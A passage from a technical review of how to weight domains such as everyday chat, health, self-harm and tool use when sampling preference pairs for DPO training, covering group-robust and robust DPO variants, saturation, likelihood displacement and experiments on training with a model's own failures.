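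Rolf and colleagues also fitted the exponent for two groups in each of five datasets, covering photographs, skin lesions, book reviews, online courses and incomes. The ten values ran from about 0.02 to 0.54. With $a=0.1$, the weights in the example would be 11%, 32%, 41% and 16%, almost the same as weights proportional to harm. But doubling a domain's pairs would then cut its failure rate by only 7%. So when the exponent is low, the best weights are more concentrated but reduce failures less. They caution against reading much into the individual values, which vary a good deal with the data. The exponents also differed between groups. When that happens, the simple formula no longer holds, and the company would have to find the best split numerically.

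Using the failure rate in place of $c_k$ can also give the company badly wrong weights. The two are proportional only if every domain had the same number of pairs when the company last trained the model. Suppose instead that it had allocated 100,000 pairs by traffic, so that chat had 90,000 and self-harm had 500. Some of the high failure rate on self-harm would then be due to a shortage of pairs, and adding a modest number would lower it a lot. With $a=1$, $c_k$ is the failure rate times the old number of pairs, and the best weights become about 53%, 25%, 8% and 13%. Self-harm still gets nearly 17 times as many pairs as before, but only a quarter of what the first calculation gave it.

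A high failure rate may also be impossible to reduce with more data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned classifiers on image and text datasets, varying one subgroup's share of a fixed amount of data from 0% to 100%. Performance on some of the subgroups where the original model did worst hardly improved as their share grew. A chest X-ray classifier did equally well on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. By contrast, a skin-lesion classifier was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none of them.

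Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between the model's internal representations of the subgroups was a better predictor of how much more data would help than the original model's performance on a subgroup or the subgroup's scarcity, neither of which was reliable. They also fitted power-law curves like the one above, but the fits were unstable. They studied yes-or-no classifiers, so the results may not carry over to DPO, but they are a good reason to run a small trial before ordering tens of thousands of pairs. The company could train once with 1,000 extra self-harm pairs and once with 4,000, and compare the failure rates on held-out prompts.

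### Keeping enough ordinary traffic

Under the square-root weights, everyday chat makes up 16% of training pairs, though it accounts for 90% of conversations. A company worried about its model's ordinary behaviour could draw 70% of the pairs in proportion to traffic and use the square-root weights only for the other 30%.

| Domain | Traffic | Proportional to harm | Square root | 70% traffic, 30% square root |
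|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 90% | 9.7% | 16.2% | 67.9% |
| Health | 6% | 32.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Self-harm | 0.5% | 43.0% | 34.1% | 10.6% |
| Tool use | 3.5% | 15.1% | 20.2% | 8.5% |

The effective sample size gives a rough measure of how much coverage of ordinary traffic each choice gives up. Imagine using the training pairs to estimate the model's average loss on ordinary traffic. Each pair from domain $k$ would have to count $s_k/w_k$ times, where $w_k$ is the sampling weight, to undo the uneven sampling. With the square-root weights, a chat pair would count 5.6 times and a self-harm pair 0.015 times, so the estimate would rest mostly on the few chat pairs. The standard formula for the size of an evenly drawn sample that would give an equally precise estimate is

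$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{\sum_k s_k^2/w_k}.$$

For 100,000 pairs, the formula gives about 20,000 under the square-root weights and 81,000 under the mixture, so the company would keep about 20% or 81% of its coverage of ordinary traffic. The formula assumes that losses vary by similar amounts in every domain and that a health pair teaches the model nothing about chat. It therefore can't predict how much general ability the model will lose, but it is a quick check for extreme weights.

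In experiments that varied the split between two groups, Rolf and colleagues found that the average loss over the whole population stayed nearly flat across the middle of the range. It rose sharply only near the extremes, such as when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of a set of animal and vehicle photographs. The loss within each group changed much more, so adjusting the split could help one group without raising the average loss much.

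The mixture also protects against a wrong value of $c_k$. If the company had allocated its previous 100,000 pairs by traffic, the model with $a=1$ predicts that the best possible weights would reduce expected harm from 465 to 142 per 100,000 conversations. The mixture would reduce it to 167, and the pure square-root weights only to 296, because they would increase failures in everyday chat more than fivefold.

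### Smoothing, limits and the choice of severity

If the company grades 20,000 randomly chosen conversations, about 100 will concern self-harm. If the true failure rate is 2%, there is a 13% chance that the graders find no failures, and any formula that multiplies by the measured failure rate would then give self-harm a weight of zero. There is also about a 5% chance that they find five or more, which would put the measured rate at 5% or higher.

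Smoothing pulls such estimates toward a prior guess. If the graders find $x$ failures in $n$ conversations, the smoothed rate is

$$\tilde f = \frac{x + m f_0}{n + m},$$

where $f_0$ is the guess and $m$ is the number of conversations it counts for. With $f_0=2\%$ and $m=100$, finding no failures gives a rate of 1%, and finding five gives 3.5%.

Setting $f_0$ to the assistant's overall failure rate of 0.12% would turn two failures in 100 conversations into a smoothed rate of 1.06%, about half the true value. This would systematically shrink the weight of the rarest and most dangerous domain. The domain's own rate at the previous release is usually a better choice, since Williams and colleagues found that, overall, old rates forecast new ones about as well as replay did.

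Even with smoothed rates, a formula can recommend extreme weights. Rolf and colleagues drew ten pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews, half history and half fantasy, fitted the power-law model to each, and used it to choose the split for a larger training set. For a new set of 40,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre ranged from 0.002% to 82%, depending on the pilot sample. On average, the fitted splits still produced better results for the worse-off genre than an equal split or one that matched the population. But a company should not rely on a single fit to set a domain's share of the preference pairs.

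Minimum and maximum shares prevent this. Drawing 70% of pairs by traffic guarantees each domain some pairs, but self-harm gets only 350 out of 100,000. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher minimum by mixing a fraction $c$ of an equal split into the weights, so that with $k$ domains none gets less than $c/k$. With four domains and $c=0.2$, the minimum is 5%.

A maximum share limits the damage from an overestimated failure rate. The maximum should also depend on how many distinct pairs exist. If the company has only 2,000 good pairs on self-harm, a 34% share of 100,000 draws uses each pair 17 times, which risks overfitting. The mixture uses each about five times. *STaR-DRO* (2026) makes a related case for limiting how far any group's weight can rise. Preference datasets usually have few examples per group, so reweighting every group can amplify noise. This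 is an argument for extending the method to preference training, but no DPO experiment has tested it yet.

Somebody has to judge severity, because it can't come from the logs. A value of 20 for self-harm means that the company would accept 20 minor failures in everyday chat to prevent one failure in the self-harm domain. Doubling the value to 40 raises the domain's share from 43% to 60% under weights proportional to harm, from 34% to 42% under the square root, and from 10.6% to 13% in the mixture. The mixture is the least sensitive to the severity value, which is an advantage when reasonable people disagree about it.

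The developer normally makes the final decision on how severe each kind of failure is, but clinicians are better placed to compare a wrong dose with a missed emergency, and users bear the consequences of both. It seems sensible to fix the severities before anyone sees the failure rates, because otherwise a team can adjust them until its preferred domain gets the largest weight. The severities must also be on a ratio scale, where a 4 is twice as bad as a 2. This need not be true of OpenAI's severity scale for its coding agents' sessions, so multiplying those ratings by failure rates would make little sense. Where failures within a domain differ greatly in severity, as they do in health, the developer can split the domain or use the average severity of the failures its reviewers found.

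### Letting the training loss set the weights

Another approach is to leave the weights open and let them change during training. The method in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* trains the model to do as well as possible on whichever group has the highest loss. With $L_g$ for the mean DPO loss in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_\pi \max_g L_g(\pi) = \min_\pi \max_{w} \sum_g w_g L_g(\pi),$$

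where the weights $w_g$ can't be negative and must add up to 1. The two sides are equal because, for any fixed model, the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. The groups in the experiments are made-up populations and countries with different preferences, but the researchers note that they could equally be topics or tasks.

The algorithm moves the weights gradually instead of jumping to the worst group. At each step it draws one pair from the pool, so a group with $N_g$ of the $N$ pairs comes up with probability $N_g/N$. It computes the pair's loss $\ell$ and updates that group's weight:

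$$w_g \leftarrow w_g \exp\!\left(\eta\,\ell\,\frac{N}{N_g}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. It then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1, and updates the model with the pair's gradient multiplied by $w_g N/N_g$. The factor $N/N_g$ makes up for the fact that pairs from small groups come up less often.

The weights depend on the accumulated loss, so small differences in loss between groups can produce large differences in weight over time. For example, suppose four domains start with equal weights and have mean losses of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65. If these losses stayed constant and $\eta$ were 0.05, the weights would be about 13%, 22%, 28% and 36% after 100 steps, and about 0.5%, 6%, 21% and 73% after 500. In practice, the extra weight should reduce the loss in the worst domain and slow the growth of its weight, but a domain whose loss does not fall could take up most of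 the training.

For convex losses, such as when only the model's last layer is trained, the researchers prove that the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps. The bound also grows with the square root of $N/N_g$ for the smallest group. If self-harm supplied 0.5% of the pairs, the bound would be about seven times as large as with four equal groups, and reaching the same bound as with equal groups would take 50 times as many steps. The method samples by group size and multiplies the loss, so it also has the noisy updates that Li and colleagues found with rare groups.

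The DPO version did well in synthetic tests. The researchers created 300 preference pairs from two groups with known rewards and eight possible responses, and repeated each test with 20 random seeds. They compared the adaptive method with ordinary DPO and with a simple correction that weights each pair inversely to its group's size. When the groups differed only in size (20% and 80% of the pairs), the adaptive method was only slightly better than the simple correction. Its advantage in the worst group was much larger when one group's preferences were also harder to learn, which correcting for size can't fix.

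The test with a language model used a variant of DPO called IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error. The researchers trained Google's small Gemma-2B model on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 examples per country. The chosen response was the letter of the most popular answer in that country, and the rejected response was another answer picked at random. Over five seeds, the adaptive method improved accuracy in the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap in loss between the best and worst countries. It did this by raising the weights of the two countries where the model had been least accurate before preference training.

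That is weak evidence about a deployed assistant, because the responses were single letters and the test set, a tenth of the data, had only about 31 questions for China. In some of the synthetic tests, the adaptive version of IPO overfitted and chose worse responses than the ordinary version, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

The researchers also warn that concentrating on the worst group may reduce average performance. They suggest blending in a set of fixed weights $\mu_g$, so that each group's total weight becomes

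$$(1-\chi)\,\mu_g + \chi\, w_g.$$

This has the same form as the mixture in the four-domain example when the fixed weights are traffic shares and $\chi=0.3$, except that the training loss determines the remaining 30%. The researchers leave the choice of $\chi$ to future work. They also expect little benefit over ordinary training when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

The more serious problem for a developer with deployment data is that the weights follow the training loss, which can stay high just because the labels are inconsistent. If a fresh annotator would agree with a label only 60% of the time, no model can get its average loss on new pairs below about 0.67. At 95% agreement, the limit is about 0.20. The adaptive method would therefore tend to put heavy weight on domains where annotators disagree, such as style or humour, regardless of how much traffic those domains get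 or how severe their failures are.

Corrado and colleagues deal with part of this problem. They first use DPO to train a specialist model for each domain and record its loss on every pair. They then train a general model, giving more weight to domains where its loss exceeds the specialist's. If disputed labels keep the specialist's loss high too, the excess is small and the domain gets little weight, though a specialist that has memorised its training labels would have a low loss even on disputed ones. Once the general model matches the specialist, the domain gets no weight.

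One version of the method multiplies the loss, and another changes how often each domain is sampled. The second wastes less computation because the first processes equal numbers of pairs from every domain, even domains with weights near zero. In tests that combined helpfulness, harmlessness and coding, the method raised average performance by up to 9.42% over uniform mixing. This is better evidence for adaptive weights in DPO than the survey experiment, but the tests covered a few broad tasks rather than the narrow domains where deployed models often fail. The method also requires an extra training run for each domain, and it can't detect a failure that the training pairs don't contain. For example, if every self-harm pair concerns an explicit request, both models can have a low loss while the deployed assistant misses indirect requests.

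### Less conservative robust training

Group robust training is a case of distributionally robust optimisation, in which a developer defines a set of possible data distributions around the training data and trains the model to do well on the worst of them. For group robust training, the set contains every mixture of the groups. Other versions of DPO allow the prompts, responses and labels to change as well.

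Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that preparing for the worst distribution is usually too cautious. That distribution may consist largely of prompts that users almost never send, and preparing for them can slow improvement on the prompts users do send. The objection is particularly strong for a developer with deployment data, because the developer has already measured what its users ask.

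Their method leaves the prompts and responses alone and allows only the preference labels to vary. Let $q$ be the estimated probability that the first response is better than the second. The method considers every probability $p$ that satisfies

$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\, q(1-q),$$

where $\rho$ sets how much doubt to allow, and trains on the one that gives the highest loss. With $\rho=0.04$ and $q=0.6$, a model that already favours the first response is trained as if the probability were only 0.50, so it gets almost no encouragement to favour that response more strongly. With $q=0.95$ the value is 0.91, and the preference remains clear. A simple formula gives the worst value of $p$ for each pair, so the method adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

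Kim and colleagues tested the method on a public-health planning task and on UltraFeedback, a public set of 60,000 preference pairs, after deliberately flipping some of the UltraFeedback preferences. They report that it handled noisy labels better than earlier versions of DPO. The method could reduce the harm from bad labels in a domain that gets many pairs, but it doesn't tell a developer how many pairs a domain should have. It also needs graded labels. If each pair has a single vote, $q$ is 0 or 1 and the method becomes ordinary DPO, so the company would have to collect several votes per pair, use a model's preference score, or soften the labels artificially.

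Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, put separate limits on how far the group weights, the prompts within each group and the labels can move. For the groups, the limit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |w_g - \alpha_g| \le \rho,$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the training set. With $\rho=0.1$, at most ten percentage points of weight can move to the worst group. They report results as good as or better than those of ordinary and earlier robust DPO on several kinds of shifted data. Their theoretical guarantee depends on the smallest group and improves slowly, with the error bound falling as the fourth root of that group's size. Halving the bound would take 16 times as many pairs.

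A limit of this kind would let a company set the main weights from measured failures and severities, and still use the training loss to give more weight to domains that are hard to learn. If the company built the training set with the mixture from the four-domain example, $\alpha_g$ for self-harm would be 10.6%, and the training loss could raise that share to at most 20.6%.

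## What theory says about uneven sampling in DPO

Mathematical analysis of the DPO loss shows that a large sampling weight can have little effect, and that some kinds of preference pair can make the model worse at what they are meant to teach. Both results conflict with the assumption behind every rule for setting sampling weights, which is that extra pairs in a domain make the model better there.

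### Pairs the model has already learned

Write $m$ for a pair's margin, which is $\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$. The gradient of the loss on that pair is

$$\nabla \ell = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 for a new pair and falls to 0.047 at a margin of 3 and 0.0067 at a margin of 5. If a company draws a pair with a margin of 3 ten times as often as a new pair, the ten draws have a combined factor of 0.47, slightly less than that of one new pair. At a margin of 5, matching a new pair would take 75 draws. The factor can't exceed 1, so a pair the model misranks badly gets at most twice the factor of a new one.

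A simple model shows how this limits a sampling weight. Suppose each draw raises a pair's margin in proportion to its factor, and other pairs have no effect on it. After training for a time $t$ with weight $w$, the margin satisfies

$$m + e^m = 1 + wt.$$

At $t=1$, a pair with a weight of 10 has a margin of 2.18, about five times the 0.44 of an ordinary pair. At $t=100$, the margins are 6.9 and 4.6, a ratio of only 1.5.

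Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, reach a similar conclusion about responses instead of single pairs. They show that one small training step changes a response's log-ratio roughly in proportion to

$$p(x,y)\,\big[P(y)-P_\theta(y)\big],$$

where $p(x,y)$ is how often the prompt and response appear in the data, $P(y)$ is the share of comparisons the response really wins, and $P_\theta(y)$ is the share the current model implies. If a response wins 95% of its comparisons and the model implies 50%, the gap is 45 percentage points. Once the model implies 90%, the gap is 5 points, and the company would have to sample the response nine times as often to get the same change. When the gap is zero, more sampling has no effect.

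That result assumes new labels from the same annotators. Suppose they prefer a response 19 times out of 20, and the margin has reached 2.94, which corresponds to a preference probability of 95%. On average, 19 of every 20 new labels push the margin up with a factor of 0.05 and one pushes it down with a factor of 0.95, so they cancel. But if the company repeats a single labelled pair, every draw pushes the margin the same way, so the model keeps moving toward certainty even if the annotator made a mistake.

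New pairs help only if they contain something the model hasn't learned. A near-copy of an old pair will probably have a wide margin too. Before paying for more pairs, the company could compare the margins on its training pairs with those on held-out pairs. If margins are wide on the training pairs and narrow on the held-out pairs, the model has learned the examples but not the domain, and new pairs should work much better than repeating old ones. If both are narrow, another pass over the old pairs may still be worthwhile. If both are wide and users still report failures, the pairs probably don't resemble the situations in which the model fails.

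### Prompts and responses outside the data

If a domain has a sampling weight of zero, its loss drops out of the training objective. The model's behaviour there can still change, because all domains share the same parameters. The reference model limits that change only indirectly. Training starts from it, and $\beta$ affects how far the model has to move on the sampled pairs, but the loss has no term that compares the trained model with the reference model on any other prompt. An assistant trained only on pairs about emergencies could start telling people with headaches to go to hospital without any increase in the training loss.

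The loss leaves a similar gap on prompts that are in the data, because it compares only two responses. Suppose the reference model gives two short answers a probability of 20% each. After training, one model gives them 30% and 10%, and another gives them 3% and 1%. The ratio is three to one in both cases, so the loss is the same, although the second model produces something else 96% of the time. Kim, Bai and colleagues prove more generally that if you take a model that minimises the loss, scale down the probabilities of all the responses in the data by a common factor, and spread the freed probability over other responses in any way, the result still minimises the loss.

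Online reinforcement learning has better protection against this, because it generates responses during training and penalises their distance from the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The average is over responses from the model in training. DPO's derivation starts from this penalty, but the finished loss never uses such responses. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, work out the consequences. They assume that the training responses come from the reference model, and show that DPO can guarantee a good result only if, for every model $\pi$ that training could produce,

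$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C.$$

Under this condition, the trained model falls short of the best one by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of its implied rewards on the training distribution. Without it, a model can fit the data almost perfectly and still have an unlimited KL penalty. Online reinforcement learning needs the condition only for models near the reference model, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded.

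The DPO guarantee is so loose for long responses that it is almost uninformative. If each token of a 200-token response has probability one half under the reference model, the whole response has probability of about $10^{-60}$, so $C$ would be at least $10^{60}$. The theorem identifies a real weakness but can't predict how much it will affect a particular model.

Real models also generalise, which often helps. Song and colleagues simulated 100 possible responses described by 16 shared features and trained on comparisons among 50 of them. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best response, which was not among the 50. In another simulation, the responses had no features in common, so the comparisons gave no information about the quality of responses outside the data. DPO still raised the average probability of those responses. Training on pairs about chest pain may also improve answers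 about strokes, but the DPO loss doesn't ensure it.

The theorem doesn't directly cover uneven sampling of domains, because Song and colleagues use the same distribution of prompts for training and testing. By a simple extension, if every prompt is at most $R$ times as common in ordinary traffic as in training, the mean squared error on traffic is at most $R$ times the error on the training mixture. In the earlier four-domain example, $R$ is 5.6 under the square-root weights because everyday chat is so scarce in the training data. If the company draws 70% of its pairs in proportion to traffic, $R$ can't exceed $1/0.7$, or about 1.4. That limit holds for every kind of prompt in the traffic, including subjects that nobody has made into a domain. This is a strong argument for drawing part of the general data at random from traffic, rather than only from a list of abilities that the company wants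 to protect.

Song and colleagues also tested a partial remedy, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on responses that the model generates during training. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO reduced the KL distance from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. They calculated the penalty on the prompts in the preference data, but because it needs no preference labels, a company could also calculate it on ordinary traffic. This would directly restrain the model on prompts outside the targeted domains. Online reinforcement learning would also need a penalty on ordinary traffic, since its penalty normally covers only its own training prompts.

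### Which responses to compare

The choice of responses affects the speed of training as well as its result. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, compare ways of drawing the two responses in a pair. They prove that when both are drawn uniformly from all possible responses, the error in the model's implied reward differences shrinks by a roughly constant ratio at each step and is at most $0.588^T$ after $T$ steps. The error shrinks faster with their mixed sampler, which combines uniform pairs with pairs in which one response is more likely under the current model than under the reference model and the other is less likely. Once the error is small, it roughly squares at each step, so an error of 0.1 would fall to about 0.01 and then 0.0001.

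The mixed sampler works by counteracting saturation. If $d$ is the model's current margin between two responses, the sampler gives the pair a total weight of

$$2 + e^{d} + e^{-d} = \frac{1}{\sigma'(d)},$$

where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the logistic function. A pair with a margin of 3 gets about 5.5 times the weight of a pair with a margin of zero, which exactly offsets the flatter slope there. This requires a new label whenever the pair comes up. With a fixed label, the extra weight would only push the margin further in the same direction.

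The proof treats each response as having its own parameter and assumes exact gradients. With noisy gradients, the guarantee is weaker. In language-model experiments, an approximate version improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on one safety dataset and 5.4% on another. The theory is about which responses to compare after a given prompt, so a company can't use it to decide how many self-harm prompts to include. It does suggest replacing old pairs as the model changes, because the current model may almost never give a bad answer found in last year's logs, and pushing that answer's probability down further achieves little.

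### When the chosen response becomes less likely

DPO can widen a pair's margin while making the chosen response less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the good answer about the diabetic brother from −42 to −45, and that of the bad answer from −40 to −50. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.403, even though the good answer becomes about 20 times less likely. The probability that both answers lose must go to other responses.

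In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that the probability can shift to answers with the opposite meaning. They trained small models on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

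Their explanation involves the vectors with which a model represents words. The model's internal state is also a vector, and moving it in a word's direction raises that word's score. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of "No" minus "Never". Suppose "No" is $(1, 0.2)$, "Never" is $(1.2, -1)$ and "Yes" is $(-1, 0.3)$, where the first number represents refusal. The difference is then $(-0.2, 1.2)$. Both words are refusals, so the subtraction removes nearly all of the refusal component, and the result points slightly toward agreement. The products of this difference with the three vectors are 0.04 for "No", −1.44 for "Never" and 0.56 for "Yes", so the score of "Yes" rises fastest. If the model first gives "No" 89%, "Yes" 10% and "Never" 1%, a small step in that direction makes "Yes" more likely and both refusals less likely.

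For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose a similarity score called CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2.$$

A high score means that the model represents the two responses in a pair similarly. In training runs on groups of 512 pairs, the groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the falls.

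Their main experiment resembles an attempt to repair a safety domain. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two responses to each unsafe prompt, and preferred refusals to non-refusals. Since the models already refused most of the prompts, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, and in those pairs a reward model picked the better one. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the chosen response also raised it, but by less.

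These were small models from 2024, trained only on unsafe prompts, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about a current model with a mixed training set. But how the pairs were generated matters for any developer who repeats the cycle. If a model refuses 90% of the time and the company draws two independent responses per prompt, 81% of the pairs will be two refusals and 18% will have one of each. At a refusal rate of 98%, only about 4% will have one of each. As the model improves, a fixed procedure therefore generates more pairs of two refusals, which are the kind that does harm in training, and a higher sampling weight adds to their number. The company could generate more responses per prompt. With twenty, about a third of the prompts would yield at least one harmful answer at the 98% rate. It could also use a logged failure as the rejected response.

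Later work complicates the explanation. Kim, Bai and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair raised the probability of the chosen response and of a response similar in meaning to it, and lowered the probability of the rejected one. With many pairs in the batch, many chosen responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to overlaps in meaning, which let the update for one pair change the probabilities of responses in another. If they're right, filtering pairs one at a time may miss some of the problem, and adding many similar prompts from a narrow domain could make it worse. But a fall in the chosen response's probability isn't always bad. In Song and colleagues' simulation with shared features, the chosen responses became less likely because probability moved to a better response outside the data. The company can't tell a harmful fall from a harmless one by the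 training loss or the log-probabilities, so it has to generate answers with the new model and grade them.

### Weights that fade with longer training

Loss weights can also lose their effect over a long training run. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained image and text classifiers with one class weighted up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights changed the models' decisions early in training, but after enough passes over the data, models trained with different weights made nearly the same decisions. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small replication, found the same pattern.

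This happens when a model is large enough to classify every training example correctly. It can then keep reducing the loss on all of them by becoming more confident, without sacrificing some for others. For simple linear models, earlier theory shows that the final boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) finds that the weights in such models affect how fast training converges. The DPO loss has the same logistic form, so the argument applies to any set of pairs that the model can rank correctly. In the simple model of margins above, a weight of 10 eventually adds about 2.3 to a pair's margin, and this gain stays the same as training continues. It is large compared with ordinary pairs' margins when those are 0.4, but small when they are 7.

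In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty, which keeps the parameters small, restored some of the effect of weighting, but dropout, another common way to limit overfitting, did not. $\beta$ cannot replace the L2 penalty, because the DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of $\beta$.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that group robust weighting needs similar restraint. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the method scored 66.4% on the worst group when they trained the model to convergence, close to the 65.7% of ordinary training. When they stopped early, it scored 77.7% and ordinary training 66.0%. They also tried sampling all six groups equally often, which meant using each example from the smallest group about 23 times as often as its natural share.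 This scored 64.8% on the worst group, no better than the 66.4% of ordinary training in the same comparison. The researchers think equal sampling overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others.

Memorisation may explain such failures. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained models of different sizes to recognise blond hair in photographs in which nearly all the blond people were women, and gave extra weight to the rare groups. The smallest model had an error of 25.6% on the worst group in the test set. The largest fitted every training photograph but had an error above 60%, apparently because it used gender as a shortcut and memorised the few exceptions. Discarding examples from the common groups worked much better than adding weight to the rare ones. Similarly, an assistant might learn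 to refuse any question that names a drug overdose, and memorise a few harmless exceptions without learning what makes them harmless.

These results only partly apply to DPO. Weights still matter in a run as short as the *Olmo 3* team's single pass. Developers usually train the type of text classifier in Byrd and Lipton's study for three or four passes, but the effect of its most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle. The risk is greater for a company that draws a few hundred pairs 15 times each. Discarding ordinary pairs avoids this repetition but leaves the model less data about ordinary traffic, so it isn't clearly an improvement for a general assistant.

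### Predictions for targeted sampling

A company could check these arguments with three small training runs. Each would give urgent symptoms 7.5% of 100,000 draws, but one would use 500 distinct pairs 15 times each, another 2,500 pairs three times each, and the third 7,500 pairs once each. If saturation matters, the 500-pair run should have the widest margins on its training pairs and the highest failure rate on new prompts. If all three fail equally often, the company can repeat the pairs it has instead of paying for new ones.

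Coverage theory predicts that side effects will appear mainly in domains that are much rarer in the training sample than in users' prompts. Because related prompts share features, harmless subjects close to the targeted one, such as ordinary headaches, should be especially prone to these side effects. A broad benchmark could easily miss them. Adding preference pairs on those neighbouring subjects, or a KL penalty on unlabelled traffic, should reduce the damage while keeping most of the improvement on emergencies.

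To test for displacement, the company could train two models on equal numbers of self-harm pairs. The first model's pairs would contain two safe responses that differ only in style, while the second's would have a real failure as the rejected response. The first model should give more harmful answers than the second, and possibly more than it did before training, even if its DPO loss falls normally. A higher sampling weight should widen the difference.

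The effect of loss weights should fade as training continues. If the company multiplies the loss on one domain by 10, the model should clearly outperform an unweighted model in that domain after one pass through the data, but by much less after ten. New preference pairs should give a more lasting advantage, because they change which examples the model has to fit.

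## Experiments on training with a model's own failures

Suppose the company trains its assistant on 7,500 pairs about urgent symptoms, and its failure rate on that topic falls from 8% to 4%. The drop doesn't show that the company chose the right prompts, because any 7,500 pairs might have made the model more careful, and answers written by physicians might have improved it on many subjects. To isolate the effect of prompt choice, an experiment has to compare the targeted pairs with the same number of ordinary pairs whose answers are equally good. Several recent experiments train a model on its mistakes or select pairs by difficulty, but few include that comparison.

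### Wrong answers to training questions

In *APT*, Rao, Lin and colleagues (2025) come closest to the idea of finding failures and repairing them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on a mixture of general instructions and specialist data, then had each model answer the training questions again. A separate judge model compared every answer with the reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. An answer that scored below 4 counted as a failure and became the rejected response in a preference pair, with the reference answer as the chosen response.

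The team then added an equal number of similar items from a large pool of instruction data, again using the model's own answers as the rejected responses. They trained on all the pairs with the DPO loss plus a supervised term that rewards imitating the chosen answer, then repeated the cycle. In the mathematics run, they found 42,000 failures among 59,000 training items and added 42,000 similar ones, making 84,000 pairs. The selection was broad, keeping 71% of the items. Because only 7,000 of the 59,000 were mathematics problems, at least five sixths of the failures were on general instructions.

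The table gives the Llama-2 results for accuracy on school mathematics problems, pass rate on programming problems (with ten attempts each) and win rate on general instructions.

| Training after the first fine-tuning | Mathematics | Coding | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 25.0 | 19.1 |
| Failures only | 36.3 | 26.6 | 23.5 |
| Failures and similar items, one round | 38.1 | 28.2 | 23.7 |
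| Failures and similar items, several rounds | 39.2 | 28.4 | 25.0 |
| All of the model's answers, unselected | 35.9 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| Failures and similar items, model grades itself | 34.8 | 26.0 | 18.7 |

The full method beat training on unselected answers by 3.3 points in mathematics and by about 1.5 points in the other two areas. But that run lacked the similar items, and the researchers don't say whether it used the same number of pairs. Training on the failures alone did about as well as training on unselected answers. So selecting the failures may have saved some training, but most of the advantage in mathematics and coding came only after the team added the similar items.

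Adding the similar items doubled the number of pairs, which might have helped regardless of what they contained. However, adding two or three times as many similar items gave lower scores, which is some evidence against this explanation. Rao and colleagues compared three ways of finding similar items but didn't compare them with items drawn at random from the pool, so it is unclear how much the similarity contributed.

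The scores also have no reported spread across random seeds. The coding test has 164 problems, so a difference of 1.6 points is fewer than three problems. The mathematics test has about 1,000 problems, so the standard error of each score is about 1.5 points. The improvement over no further training is more convincing because it appears in all three areas and for both models. The average on seven general benchmarks changed by less than half a point.

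When the model graded its own answers, nearly all of the improvement disappeared (last row of the table), which matters for any developer who relies on automatic grading. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that grade user complaints.

### Prompts the model sometimes gets right

A prompt that the model always fails gives it no good response of its own to learn from. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore treat such prompts separately in *DT-Guard*. Their model, a safety classifier built on the four-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, labels users' prompts and assistants' responses as safe, unsafe or borderline. After a first round of supervised training on about 812,000 examples, they ran the classifier three times on each training example. They left out the examples it labelled correctly every time and gave it more supervised training on those it got wrong every time.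 For examples with mixed results, they made preference pairs from its correct and incorrect outputs for DPO training.

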